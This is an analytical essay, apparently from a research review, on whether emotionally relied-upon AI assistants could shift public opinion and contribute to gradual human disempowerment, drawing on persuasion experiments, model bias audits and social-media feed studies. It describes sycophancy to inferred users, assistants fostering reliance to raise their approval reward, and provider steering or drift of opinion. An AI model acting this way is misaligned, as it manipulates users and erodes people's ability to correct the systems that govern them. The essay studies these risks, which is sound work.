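A two-point shift among the users of one assistant would not be a two-point shift in public opinion. Many voters don't use that assistant, some of its users never discuss politics with it, and a rival may be pushing its own users the other way. Multiplying four numbers gives a rough idea of what is left:

average shift in the population = reach × effect × persistence × net agreement

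Reach is the share of the population that has the slanted conversations, which is smaller than the share that uses the assistant. Effect is the average change in those people's opinions just after the conversation, in points on a 0–100 scale. Persistence is the share of that change that remains on the day that matters, such as election day. Net agreement is the share of the total push in one direction minus the share in the other. It is 1 if all the assistants push in the same direction and 0 if they cancel out.

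The formula ignores what people tell their neighbours afterwards, which could add to the shift, and any backlash, which could reduce it.

### A worked example

This example is an illustration with round figures. In the persuasion experiments, a conversation with a model that argued for one side moved opinions by about 10 points, and about 40% of that remained after a month, which leaves 4 points. Kirk and colleagues found that 4% of UK adults used AI daily for company or emotional support, and that 33% had done so at least once in a year. Suppose that every assistant pushes the same way. If the push reaches only the daily users, the population average moves by

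0.04 × 10 × 0.4 × 1 = 0.16 points

If it reaches everyone who used AI this way during the year, the average moves by

0.33 × 10 × 0.4 × 1 = 1.32 points

The number of votes these two small shifts would change depends on how many people are near the middle. If opinions follow a bell curve centred on 50 with a standard deviation of 30 points, a one-point shift moves about 1.3% of people across the midpoint. The smaller shift would then change about 0.2% of votes, and the larger one about 1.8%. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) covers 48 Swiss federal votes between March 2021 and March 2026. The winning side in the closest vote had 50.4%, and only the larger shift would have reversed that result. On a familiar issue such as abortion, fewer people are near the middle, so fewer would change sides.

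The table shows how the result depends on the assumptions.

| Audience | Further assumption | Average shift, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Daily emotional users (4%) | None | 0.16 |
| Daily emotional users (4%) | The assistant repeats its argument every month | 0.27 |
| Daily emotional users (4%) | Attachment doubles the effect | 0.32 |
| Emotional users in the past year (33%) | None | 1.32 |
| Emotional users in the past year (33%) | Assistants with 60% of these users push one way, and the rest push the other way | 0.26 |
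| Emotional users in the past year (33%) | Assistants with half of these users push each way | 0 |
| Half of all adults | The effect is only 5 points | 1.00 |

Doubling the effect to 20 points is a generous allowance for attachment, since even the most persuasive set-up in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues moved opinions by only 15.9 points on average. Yet the daily users would shift the population average only a quarter as much as the larger group does without attachment. For them to match the larger group's effect, attachment would have to multiply the effect on each person by more than eight, enough to move people most of the way across the scale in one conversation.

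Daily users also give an assistant many chances to repeat itself. If each monthly conversation adds its full effect to what remains of the earlier ones, the shift that is left just before the next conversation approaches

10 × (0.4 + 0.4² + 0.4³ + …) = 10 × 0.4 ÷ (1 − 0.4) = 6.7 points

instead of 4. The same sum for weekly conversations comes to about 39 points, which is hard to believe. Someone who has heard an argument nine times has probably already taken from it whatever they are going to take. The effects must stop adding up at some point.

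Competing assistants that lean in the opposite direction can cancel most of a shift in average opinion even if they have fewer users. If assistants with 60% of users lean one way and assistants with 40% lean the other, net agreement is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, which reduces a shift of 1.32 points to 0.26. With an even split, the average doesn't move.

In most versions of this calculation, reach among ordinary users matters more than deep attachment among a few. A provider that moved half of all adults by 5 points would have six times the influence of one that moved only the daily emotional users by 10 points. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed heightened attachment. Even if OpenAI could move all of them from 0 to 100, the average opinion among weekly users would rise by only 0.15 points. Emotional reliance could still matter a great deal by increasing reach, because someone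 who talks to an assistant about their day is more likely to discuss the news with it than someone who uses it only for spreadsheets.

These figures are closer to upper limits on what steering could do than to estimates of what is happening. The 33% includes people who sought comfort once and never mentioned politics, and the 10 points came from models instructed to persuade. Frantzi and colleagues measured a shift of nearly 4 points when GPT-4o had no instructions to take a side on feminism, which may be a better starting point for estimating drift. With the same reach and persistence, that shift would move the population average by about half a point.

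### Whether assistants lean the same way

The persuasion experiments reveal little about net agreement, because the researchers chose which side each model argued for. Most of the evidence comes from political questionnaires, on which the models' results look very similar. *The Hidden Bias* (2025) reports that every model it tested scored as economically left and socially libertarian on the Political Compass, a popular online test, and suggests that shared training data may be the reason. *PoliticsBench* (2026) put eight models through role-played scenarios and scored them from −100 for the most conservative values to 100 for the most liberal. Seven models averaged between 19 and 39. Grok averaged −7.8, which was not significantly different from zero.

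Barmettler gave 66 models the Smartvote questionnaire, which Swiss voters use to find candidates who share their views, and compared the answers with those of 184 members of parliament. All the models clustered to the left of parliament's centre, and their country of origin made no significant difference. The leading models of different families agreed with one another more (92.3%) than politicians in the same party did (88.6%). If models influenced users in the direction of their questionnaire answers, net agreement would be close to 1.

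The leftward lean disappeared when Barmettler gave leading models the official summaries of the 48 referendums and told them to vote. The models had agreed slightly more with the Social Democrats than with the Centre party on the questionnaire, but they agreed with the Centre party more often on the referendums, by 22 percentage points. Two models voted no on most proposals. Grok approved 3 of the 48 and Mistral's model approved 8, and both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates.

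Some of this centrism may come from memorization. GPT-5.4 voted with the Swiss majority 97.9% of the time, and the results of many of these referendums could have been in its training data. A model that had memorized the results would tend to agree with the parties that usually win, which in Switzerland are probably the centrist ones.

The evidence on news summaries, which are closer to what people ordinarily ask for, is also mixed. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) had four models, including versions of GPT and Gemini, write neutral summaries of 1,018 reports from centrist outlets. The summaries resembled left-leaning coverage of the same events more than right-leaning coverage. But *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) gave models a balanced set of articles and found that model families leaned in different directions. Small Qwen models produced the most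 left-leaning summaries, while about half of the output from Llama models leaned right. Relatively few people confide in these open models, but the results show that a lean models share on questionnaires does not necessarily carry over to other tasks.

A model's political lean also depends on who seems to be asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, 500 survey questions on which Americans divide sharply by party. With no information about the user, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats on 70–77% of the questions. That share fell to 14–43% when one added sentence identified the user as a conservative Republican, and rose to 85–93% when it identified the user as a progressive Democrat.

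If an assistant had equal numbers of both kinds of user, its answers would be closer to the Democrats' between 50% and 68% of the time on average, so the shared lean would shrink but probably not disappear. The models also seem to have treated an unidentified user as liberal. When Törnberg and Schimmel had the models pick the answer that such a user wanted to hear, the models picked the Democratic one 75% of the time. A questionnaire may therefore partly measure a model's prediction of what the researcher wants to hear.

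An assistant that someone has confided in for a year has probably picked up clues to their politics and may adapt its answers to fit. A new user who asks the same question without giving any context would get an answer closer to the assistant's default lean. Long reliance could therefore reduce net agreement among users even if it made each of them easier to influence, unless the provider was deliberately steering opinion and had trained the assistant not to adapt.

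An assistant's political lean can also depend on the language in which people use it. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) compared five ways of prompting nine models on 24 political issues, and changing the prompt's language was the most effective way to change a model's stance. In Barmettler's referendums, GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four Swiss national languages 98% of the time, but Mistral's model did so only 50%. A lean that an assistant shows to English speakers may therefore not reach people who use it in another language.

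None of these studies measured people's opinions. A model that takes a side when a test makes it choose between "agree" and "disagree" might still give a voter a fair account of both sides. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) found a left-libertarian tendency mainly in larger models, but cautions against treating it as proof of a stable preference. The questionnaires show that models could plausibly push opinion in the same direction, but they are poor evidence of how far.

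### Narrower information

Assistants could also push people in the same direction by leaving things out. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, a study by researchers at Aalborg University, the University of Copenhagen and elsewhere, measured how varied the information from 27 models was. The researchers gave each model 200 differently worded requests on each of 155 topics, such as democracy, the Berlin Wall and K-pop. They then used software to split the answers into 70 million individual claims and to group the claims that meant the same thing. If pᵢ is the share of claims that fall into group i, the diversity of the answers is

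D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

D is the number of equally common claims that would provide the same variety. If a model made ten different claims equally often, D would be 10. If one claim made up 91% of the total and the other nine made up 1% each, D would be about 1.6.

GPT-5 had the most varied output of any model, with an average D of 2,621. The first 40 Google search results averaged 3,110, which is 18.7% higher, and the true gap is probably larger because of how the researchers adjusted for sample size. Letting models draw on search results closed about 30% of the average gap between models and search. Larger models were less varied than smaller ones, perhaps because they memorise more of the standard account. But diversity has risen over the past three years in every model family except Qwen, which is evidence against the fear that assistants are steadily shrinking what people know.

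The comparison with search is about what a whole population might see. If a million people each read a few different web pages about the Berlin Wall, they will collectively come across facts that a million ChatGPT users may not. This is true even though hardly anyone reads 40 pages on the subject, and a person who reads only the top result may learn less than one who asks GPT-5. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, also found that leading models often reduce a large range of valid answers to a few standard ones.

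Less variety does not by itself move opinion left or right, and Wright and colleagues did not measure whether the missing claims were true or which side they favoured. For topics specific to one country, however, they compared the models' claims with Wikipedia in English and in the local language. In five of eight countries, the claims reflected the English version significantly more, and in none did they reflect the local version significantly more. If people around the world learn their own history from assistants, this could move them all towards English speakers' accounts of it. But all the requests were in English, so the study doesn't show what a Brazilian would learn by asking in Portuguese.

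### What happens when a company changes a feed

Social media offers a useful comparison, because researchers have changed people's real feeds for weeks and then measured their opinions. Around the 2020 US election, academics and staff at Meta ran several such experiments on Facebook and Instagram. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* describes one that replaced the algorithm's ranking with a newest-first feed for three months. Users saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, but their polarisation, political knowledge and other key attitudes did not change significantly.

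Princeton's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2023) summarises another experiment, in which a random subset of 23,000 Facebook users saw no reshared posts for three months. They saw much less political news, but the researchers again found no change in polarisation or political attitudes. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment on 23,377 users, some of whom saw less from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics. Such content made up 36% of what that group saw, compared with 54% in the control group. Three months of this had no measurable effect on eight attitudes.

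*The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* tested the most drastic change, taking people off the platforms. Some of its approximately 35,000 participants deactivated their accounts for six weeks before the vote. The effects on polarisation, turnout and views of the candidates were close to zero. Leaving Facebook may have reduced support for Trump, but the result did not meet the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance.

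These results are reassuring about social media, but less so about assistants. Seeing fewer like-minded posts would presumably move conservatives slightly left and liberals slightly right, so even a successful intervention would have had a net agreement near zero. Political posts also made up only about 7% of the median user's feed. And Nyhan and colleagues could confidently rule out only effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. That is 3.6 points on the scale in the worked example, nearly three times the population shift that would have reversed the closest Swiss vote. Even with 23,000 people, the experiment could therefore have missed a politically important effect.

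X provides a better test of political influence in one direction. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 US users to an algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. The algorithm showed more conservative posts and far fewer posts from news organisations. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on moved views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, these users were 5.5 percentage points more likely to consider the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable. Party loyalty did not change, and the shift seems to have come almost entirely from Republicans and independents.

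On the scale used above, 0.12 standard deviations is 3.6 points, about the effect that remains a month after a persuasive conversation with a model. The feed had this effect during ordinary use, without any such conversation. Assistants that consistently slant the news might have a similar effect on people who would never agree to debate a chatbot.

Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who were already using it. Gauthier and colleagues suggest this is because the algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following afterwards. That would help explain why the Facebook and Instagram experiments found so little, since turning an algorithm off doesn't undo its earlier effects. However, only 24% of the participants had been using the chronological feed, and they may have differed from the others in ways the survey did not capture. Assistants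 have no list of followed accounts, so the effects of a slant might wear off faster after a provider removed it.

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports a shorter experiment during the 2024 election campaign, which used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 people for a week. Moving hostile partisan posts far down the feed made people 2.1 points warmer towards the other party on a 0-to-100 scale, while adding more of them made people 2.5 points colder. The researchers compare the size of these changes to about three years' growth in partisan hostility in the United States. Almost three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X. The final survey came the day after the experiment ended, so it doesn't show how long the changes lasted.

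According to the Cato Institute, research on the 2020 campaign found that an extra $1,000 of party spending on Facebook and Instagram advertisements gained at most 30 net votes. At that rate, 100,000 votes would cost at least $3.3 million, if the returns held up at that scale. An AI provider that wanted to influence its own users would not have to pay to reach them.

### Why effects may shrink outside the laboratory

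The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concludes that AI-driven influence in the real world is documented but not yet widespread. It cites attempts to change political opinions and to trick people out of money. But AI companies that investigated covert influence campaigns using their models found little evidence that people had shared the material widely. Only about 1% of the content that social media users see flagged as misleading is AI-generated.

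Bengio and colleagues give several reasons why effects may be smaller outside experiments. One is that distributing material often costs more than producing it, though this is little obstacle for a provider with its own audience.

People also have more to lose by changing their minds in real life than in a survey, which should make them careful about moving their savings or stopping a medicine. Personal risk protects elections much less. A single vote hardly ever changes the result, so being wrong about a ballot measure has almost no personal consequences for the voter.

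Competing views could limit the influence of any one source, lowering both persistence and net agreement in the formula. How much they protect people depends on where they come from. A voter who checks ChatGPT's answer against Gemini's gains little if both have the same slant, while one who asks a well-informed friend may gain a lot.

The evidence that real-world influence is limited also comes mostly from searches for fake content and organised campaigns, which would not detect a slant in private conversations with a popular assistant. This evidence therefore supports the conclusion that outsiders have not yet used AI to sway many people, but it is much weaker evidence about influence from providers or from drift.

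Some laboratory effects may hold up better than others. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment with 2,190 people in which three rounds of conversation with a model reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 16.5 percentage points, and the effect was still present two months later. In another experiment they cite, 1,506 people spent five minutes writing about social media with suggestions from a biased AI. Participants' views moved by 13 percentage points, and fewer than 30% noticed the bias. Assistants help with a lot of writing, so a slant in their suggestions could reach people who never ask them a political question.

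## Theory: whether this would be a separate route to gradual disempowerment

If a slanted assistant tipped a referendum, voters could hold another one. Gradual disempowerment is worse because people could no longer undo it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts surviving humans as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to regain it. Neither dependence on AI nor a large shift in opinion has to lead to that.

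### How people could lose influence without a takeover

The best-known argument that disempowerment could happen slowly comes from Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*. They begin with why economies, cultures and states serve people. People control these systems deliberately, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy, and the systems also depend on people to function. A government that relies on workers to pay taxes and soldiers to obey orders has some reason to keep both reasonably content, even if it never holds an election.

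AI that can do people's work would remove that need. People could still vote and shop, but their votes and spending would count for less if they earned a smaller share of all income and officials relied on AI to write and apply the law. Losing influence in one area would also speed up its loss in the others, because wealth buys political influence and politics shapes what people believe. This could happen without any AI seeking power, because each company or ministry would replace people where AI was cheaper or better.

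Emotional reliance belongs to the cultural part of the argument. Ideas, customs and stories compete for attention, and until now they have needed people to hold them and pass them on. A belief that ruined the people who held it tended to die out with them. This limited how harmful a culture could become, though only weakly, since some terrible ideologies have lasted for generations. AI can now write the stories and arguments, choose which ones people see and learn from the results, so an idea could spread without benefiting its human audience. Companions add to this because they offer affection and patience that many people don't get from anyone else, so people would willingly talk their ideas over with an AI instead of with each other.

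Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Relative disempowerment means that people's share of influence shrinks while their lives stay comfortable or even improve. For example, if AI produced a hundred times as much music as people do, human musicians would make a tiny share of the total, but listeners might be better off than ever. They accept that this is not obviously bad in itself. Absolute disempowerment means that people also lose influence over their own lives, and may eventually be unable to secure what they need to survive. A population that happily confided in assistants would at most be relatively disempowered, so the argument also has to show that people in that position could not stop things from getting worse.

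Sahoo (2026), in *Memetic Capture*, argues that they could not, because people notice when they can't find work but don't feel a loss when their own wants have changed. This is a real difficulty, but it also makes the claim hard to test, since it is as consistent with contented users as with angry ones. The paper's main precedent is also weaker than it suggests. It states that recommendation algorithms have shifted elections and radicalised politics, but among the large experiments, those on Facebook and Instagram found almost no effect on attitudes, and only the one on X found a clear shift.

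Sahoo does propose some measures that don't depend on anyone feeling a loss. One is the share of social time that people spend with other people:

participation = hours with people ÷ (hours with people + hours with AI)

Someone who spends three hours a day with people and one with an assistant would score 0.75. A falling national average would show that habits were changing, but not that anyone had lost influence.

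### From one person's loss to a society's

Sharma and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote the gradual disempowerment paper, connect the individual and structural kinds of loss. They expect people to compete with human-AI teams before they compete with fully autonomous AI. If these teams work faster or better but express values other than the users' own, a growing share of important work will stop reflecting what people care about, even though all of it is done in a person's name.

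Suppose a town asks residents whether to clear a forest. A hundred people each write one comment on their own, and 20 others each use an AI assistant to send ten, so 200 of the 300 comments come from the assistant's users. If the assistant usually ranks jobs above wildlife, two-thirds of the comments may do the same, whatever those 20 people would have written themselves.

This requires that the teams win and the assistant changes their values in a consistent direction. It is plausible that they would win, but the evidence for a consistent direction is much weaker, because severe cases were rare in the Claude conversations and Claude mostly confirmed what users already thought. Sharma and colleagues also suggest that individual losses compound. Someone who leaves a husband because of a false belief then lives in circumstances that reflect the belief, and may never find out that it was false.

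Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, gives a mathematical account of how one person's reliance could grow. Let ε be the share of the time that a person does what an adviser says. After each conversation it becomes

new ε = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε)

where η is how strongly the adviser builds reliance and δ is how quickly reliance fades. Take η = 0.03 and δ = 0.01 as an illustration. A person who starts at zero follows the advice about 53% of the time after 30 conversations, and the share levels off at η ÷ (η + δ), or 75%.

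Oberman then asks what the person could still secure if the adviser gave the worst possible advice. Under the model's assumptions, this guaranteed minimum never rises as ε grows and generally falls, even if the advice is excellent. The measure draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit's idea of freedom as non-domination, under which a slave with a kind master is still not free.

The most useful result is that a provider could make an assistant more inclined to foster dependence just by giving it a longer memory. An adviser rewarded for approval in each round has to choose between simply answering and putting effort into building reliance that will increase its reward later. In one of Oberman's examples, the best strategy is never to build reliance in sessions of up to 15 rounds, but to build it in sessions of 16, even though the reward is the same in both cases. Resetting the memory often enough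 removes the incentive, but it does not restore what the person has already lost.

The model is deliberately simple. It covers one person and one adviser, with no friends or rival assistants. The person either follows the advice or does what they would have done anyway, whereas real people also use advice to make plans of their own. The person's goals never change, so the model leaves out the cultural change that worries Sahoo.

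Oberman would also disagree with Sharma and colleagues about some cases. Oberman's example is a driver who follows an app's directions for a year and can no longer find the way alone. Sharma and colleagues do not consider people disempowered if they lose the skill of navigating by the stars after getting GPS, because they can still see the world accurately and act on their values. This definition is better for judging whether an assistant has harmed someone, but Oberman's is better for judging how exposed a society is, because a provider can change owners or alter its assistant's hidden instructions overnight.

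### Four tests in one imagined country

To be more than a sum of individual harms, a route to disempowerment should pass four tests. It should shift people's beliefs together, affect people who never use assistants, and weaken the means of correction, such as elections, the press, friends and the wish to object. It should also be able to do all this while each user is content.

In a hypothetical country of one million voters, 600,000 confide in AI assistants. The country is about to vote on whether an AI system should set town budgets. Before assistants became popular, 490,000 people would have voted yes.

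**Beliefs shift together.** Suppose conversations with assistants change 60,000 votes over several years. If 30,000 people move each way, support stays at 490,000 and the proposal fails, though the assistants may have misled many of those people. If 39,000 move towards yes and 21,000 towards no, the proposal passes with 508,000 votes. That net change is 1.8% of voters, about the same as the larger shift in the earlier example.

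The push could be non-political. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) suggests that moderation systems built to reduce conflict may also remove useful disagreements, and so bias culture towards consensus. This drift is plausible, but a bias towards consensus does not determine which beliefs people will come to share.

**Non-users are affected.** The 400,000 people who never use an assistant now have budgets set by AI, but this is too easy a test because losing a vote always affects the losers. A stronger test is whether their own beliefs or opportunities change. Suppose a bereavement group has 12 members and needs at least eight to keep its room at the library. If five leave to talk to an assistant, the group closes, and the other seven lose it without having used an assistant. Sahoo considers this displacement of human conversation partners the deepest of AI's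 effects on culture. The displacement remains speculative, since people who talked to a sycophantic model in the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues spent no less time with others.

**Correction weakens.** Four years later the country votes on repeal. If newspapers investigate the system and people argue about it with friends, its opponents win back 10,000 votes, support falls to 498,000 and the towns get their budgets back. If most people now discuss the system only with their assistants, opponents may win back 5,000, and it survives with 503,000. After a few more terms, hardly anyone at the town halls knows how to write a budget, so even a successful repeal would achieve little. This test is the closest to the definition of permanent disempowerment because it concerns whether people can recover what they have lost.

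**Each user is content.** Suppose all 60,000 people who changed their votes are pleased with their assistants. Nobody complains, sues or switches to a rival, so the usual warning signs are missing. This could happen, since Claude users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs gave above-average ratings. But users would also be content if their assistants were good. One way to tell the difference is to give people the missing information. If the 39,000 learned that their assistants had offered two arguments for the system for every one against, and most of them objected, the assistants had harmed them by the users' own standards. If most didn't mind, it would be much harder to say what they had lost.

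Flattery can keep users content without pushing them in a shared direction, so it can pass one of the four tests and fail another. A crude change like those to Grok could push many people the same way, but users would soon notice it. Emotional reliance would be a separate route to gradual disempowerment only if it passed all four tests at once.

### Private comfort and public argument

Assistants could weaken correction without changing average opinion. *AI Emotional Dependency and the Quiet Erosion of Democratic Life* (De Alencar, 2025) argues that democracy needs people who can listen, negotiate and put up with one another, and that they learn this from other people, who are often frustrating. An AI companion offers company without disagreement or risk, so its users get less practice at dealing with difference, and some withdraw from the groups where people deliberate and act together.

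De Alencar draws on the philosopher Byung-Chul Han, who argues that people in the digital age submit to control voluntarily because it feels like freedom. The essay also cites the sociologist Sherry Turkle on technology that simulates connection without the vulnerability of a relationship, and Anthony Elliott on how personalised intimacy lets people avoid those who differ from them. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) adds that companions lead people to meet their social needs through private exchanges on a company's platform rather than through community or institutional care.

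Hartzog and Silbey (2025), in *How AI Destroys Institutions*, extend the concern to universities, the press and the rule of law, which they consider essential to democracy. According to Jotwell's summary, they argue that people unused to the friction of dealing with others will not respect institutions or even understand their purpose.

De Alencar's essay offers theory and examples but no measurements, and it overstates how agreeable the products are. It claims that the user of a companion is never contradicted, but even the flattering AI that Conlon and Schwardmann tested brought opposing views closer together. The trials by DeepMind and by Ibrahim and colleagues gave mixed evidence on withdrawal. Someone who previously had nobody to discuss politics with does not give up public debate by talking to ChatGPT.

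*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) argues that AI should be used to help people deliberate, but warns that citizens who let a model form their opinions may become worse at reasoning for themselves. It also warns that if an AI produces agreement without human deliberation, people miss the civic learning that makes agreement valuable. Its proposed safeguards include offering several options instead of one recommendation, making AI help optional and intentionally adding some friction. A provider that trains its assistant on users' approval has little reason to add friction.

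If de Alencar is right, flattery could contribute to disempowerment even though it moves people in opposite directions. A million people who have each become surer of their own opinions might struggle to agree that something else was going wrong, such as AI taking over their jobs or their government. This could happen without their having a shared belief for anyone to exploit.

### Churches, newspapers and broadcasters

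People have always got many of their beliefs from a few powerful sources. A medieval priest heard private confessions, knew the family and answered to a distant authority, and ChatGPT is in a similar position. But the priests' influence did not prevent the Reformation.

Sahoo replies that earlier technologies, including the printing press, amplified human participation in culture, whereas AI can replace it. AI could do this, but it is less clear that assistants do so now, since most of their users still talk to other people.

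A better reply is that the old institutions had human staff, who sometimes resisted. Martin Luther was a priest, and journalists and broadcasters sometimes resign or leak documents. A provider needs engineers to change its assistant, and they can refuse, but it does not need the cooperation of a million human confidants. The models offer little resistance, since those tested by Chen and colleagues almost never refused to argue for their assigned side. Newspapers and broadcasts are also public, so rivals can quote and attack them, while an assistant's slant is spread across private conversations that nobody else reads. These differences make an assistant's influence harder to correct, but they don't show that correction would fail.

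### Who would hold the power

If a provider steers its users, some people gain the power that others lose. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales observes that a group of humans could use AI to seize power and so disempower everyone else. That would be terrible, but humanity as a whole would not have lost control.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a response to Kulveit and colleagues, applies this objection to their whole argument. Its author thinks the most convincing versions of that argument either depend on misaligned AI, meaning AI that does not do what people want, or end with power concentrated among a few people. If AI were aligned, the leaders of countries and AI companies could ask truthful assistants whether they were about to lose control, and coordinate to prevent it. The author considers scenarios in which everyone loses power despite aligned AI about ten times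 less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

In a reply under the essay, Kulveit questions whether formal power will remain real power. The British government still does much in the name of a king who has little say in it. An AI that serves the state might likewise serve the institution and not the people nominally in charge. Another commenter objects that kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I was executed, and Parliament's supporters overthrew James II. This history is better evidence that rulers fight to keep power than that they lose it unnoticed, although later British monarchs gave up their remaining power peacefully.

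The objection holds for steering, because the owner who chooses the slant is a human whom a country can sue or regulate. It does not hold for drift, which nobody chooses, or for a model that pursues its own goal. So whether emotional reliance could lead to gradual disempowerment in the strict sense depends on influence that no person directs, and there is less evidence for such influence than for providers' ability to steer.

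Handing decisions to AI is not always a loss either. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. Voters in the imagined country would have lost little if the budget system reliably gave them the schools and roads they wanted and they could still replace it if it failed.

### Whether people would push back

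*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also argues that a slow problem gives people time to understand it and respond, and that people whom AI exploits will visibly do badly, while those who use it well will prosper and be copied by others. This seems likely for someone who neglects a job to spend all day with an AI companion. It is much less likely for a voter whose assistant has moved them a few points on a budget system, because such a shift has no visible effect on how well their life goes.

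The essay also tries to make the strongest case for the opposing view. People might prefer assistants that flatter them and their political faction. Companies that sold blunter assistants would lose customers and might stop offering them. Eventually no popular assistant would warn people that anything was wrong, and people would treat warnings from others as attacks. The author finds this argument more convincing than expected but still doubts it, because assistants have to be truthful wherever users can check, and that habit of truthfulness might carry over to harder questions.

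A commenter adds that if AI makes witty writing cheap, people who defend human control could produce material about as engaging as their opponents' with 1% of the money. In the commenter's example, the court of Louis XVI read Voltaire because few writers on its own side were as witty. The argument is a good reason to doubt that AI could win a cultural contest through volume alone, provided people see both sides. But when someone asks an assistant about politics, the provider has a lot of control over which side they see.

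*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) makes the fullest case that people would resist. It criticises the scenario described by Kulveit and colleagues and a similar one by Kasirzadeh, in which many smaller harms from AI accumulate until society collapses. Jedlička objects that both scenarios include only feedback loops that make the problem worse, and that the people in them hardly organise, strike or revolt. Jedlička regards this as technological determinism, the assumption that technology follows its own logic while society adapts, and notes that Kulveit and colleagues liken disempowered people to "cattle in an industrial farm".

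The paper describes several social mechanisms that could change the course of events:

- **Interpretation.** People act on what they believe about a technology, whether or not it is true, just as a rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail. A widespread belief that assistants manipulate people could empty even an honest one.
- **Mobilisation.** The Luddites broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood's writers won protections against AI in 2023. Jedlička imagines a future conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on AI, and the people it has displaced.
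- **Lock-in.** Early choices can be hard to reverse. In 1846 Parliament settled a dispute over the width of British railway tracks, and choices about training data and rules may likewise persist in later models.
- **Divergence between countries.** The United States, the European Union and China have such different institutions that a single worldwide slide is unlikely.
- **Attachment and reactance.** People who bond with AI may defend it. Others may feel that it threatens their freedom and resist, a response that psychologists call reactance.

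Together these could produce what Jedlička calls a social singularity. A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI progress becomes explosive. A social singularity occurs when the expectation of such a point disrupts society enough to redirect AI development. For example, fear of superintelligence could lead governments to halt the training of new models before superintelligence exists.

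This is a strong critique of any forecast in which society slides into disempowerment smoothly and without opposition. Users are also less passive than such forecasts imply. *Digital Companionship* (2025), a study of highly engaged ChatGPT and Replika users, found that many wanted to reserve citizenship and government for humans, despite their good relationships with chatbots. But one 23-year-old participant thought AI might be better than people at choosing political candidates.

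The critique is less convincing about emotional reliance than about jobs. The Luddites could see the machines that threatened their wages. But people show reactance only when they feel they are losing a freedom, and someone whom an assistant comforts every night may not feel that. In the clearest mobilisation by attached users so far, they demanded that OpenAI keep GPT-4o available. Lock-in even supports Kulveit and colleagues' argument, because it makes mistakes harder to undo. Differences between countries might protect humanity as a whole without helping the citizens of a country that had lost control.

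Jedlička concedes that the future could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest broke out, and that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order. Jedlička also accepts that societies have often escaped technological traps but may not escape this one. Kulveit and colleagues do not assume that people are helpless, since they propose measuring disempowerment, limiting AI's influence and strengthening that of humans. Jedlička's mechanisms therefore make a smooth loss of human influence less likely, but people could still resist a gradual loss and fail to stop it.

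### Whether culture would be enough

People with unusual beliefs or tastes still have votes and money. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that as long as people are much richer than AI systems, they will control culture through what they pay for, even if AI produces nearly all of it.

Kulveit replies that this argument treats people's preferences as fixed, when culture largely forms them. His example is anonymous accounts run from India and Pakistan that influence right-wing debate in the United States, although their owners have hardly any money. The essay's author answers that humans will own the AI systems that produce culture, so humans will still shape those preferences. But this applies to the people who own the systems, not to people in general, which again suggests concentrated power more than a loss for humanity as a whole.

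Another co-author of the paper objects that the essay examines the economy, culture and the state separately, although the main danger is that losses in each reinforce losses in the others. The co-author worries most about a case in which handing AI as much power as possible, as fast as possible, becomes a popular idea. The essay's author replies by asking why the three wouldn't reinforce one another for the better, since they start out serving people fairly well. Neither side has evidence that settles this.

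Emotional reliance could link culture and the economy. According to the essay, AI systems have no competitive reason to own property, since people can compete just as well by having AI make money for them, but it might happen as a side effect of people empathising more with AI. If people became fond enough of their assistants to grant them legal rights, including the right to own companies, AI systems could start accumulating wealth, and people's share of it could shrink with their consent. Kirk and colleagues found a gap in belief in AI consciousness between users of warm and cold models. This offers a little support for the first step in that chain, but people could easily believe that an assistant has feelings without wanting it to own a company.
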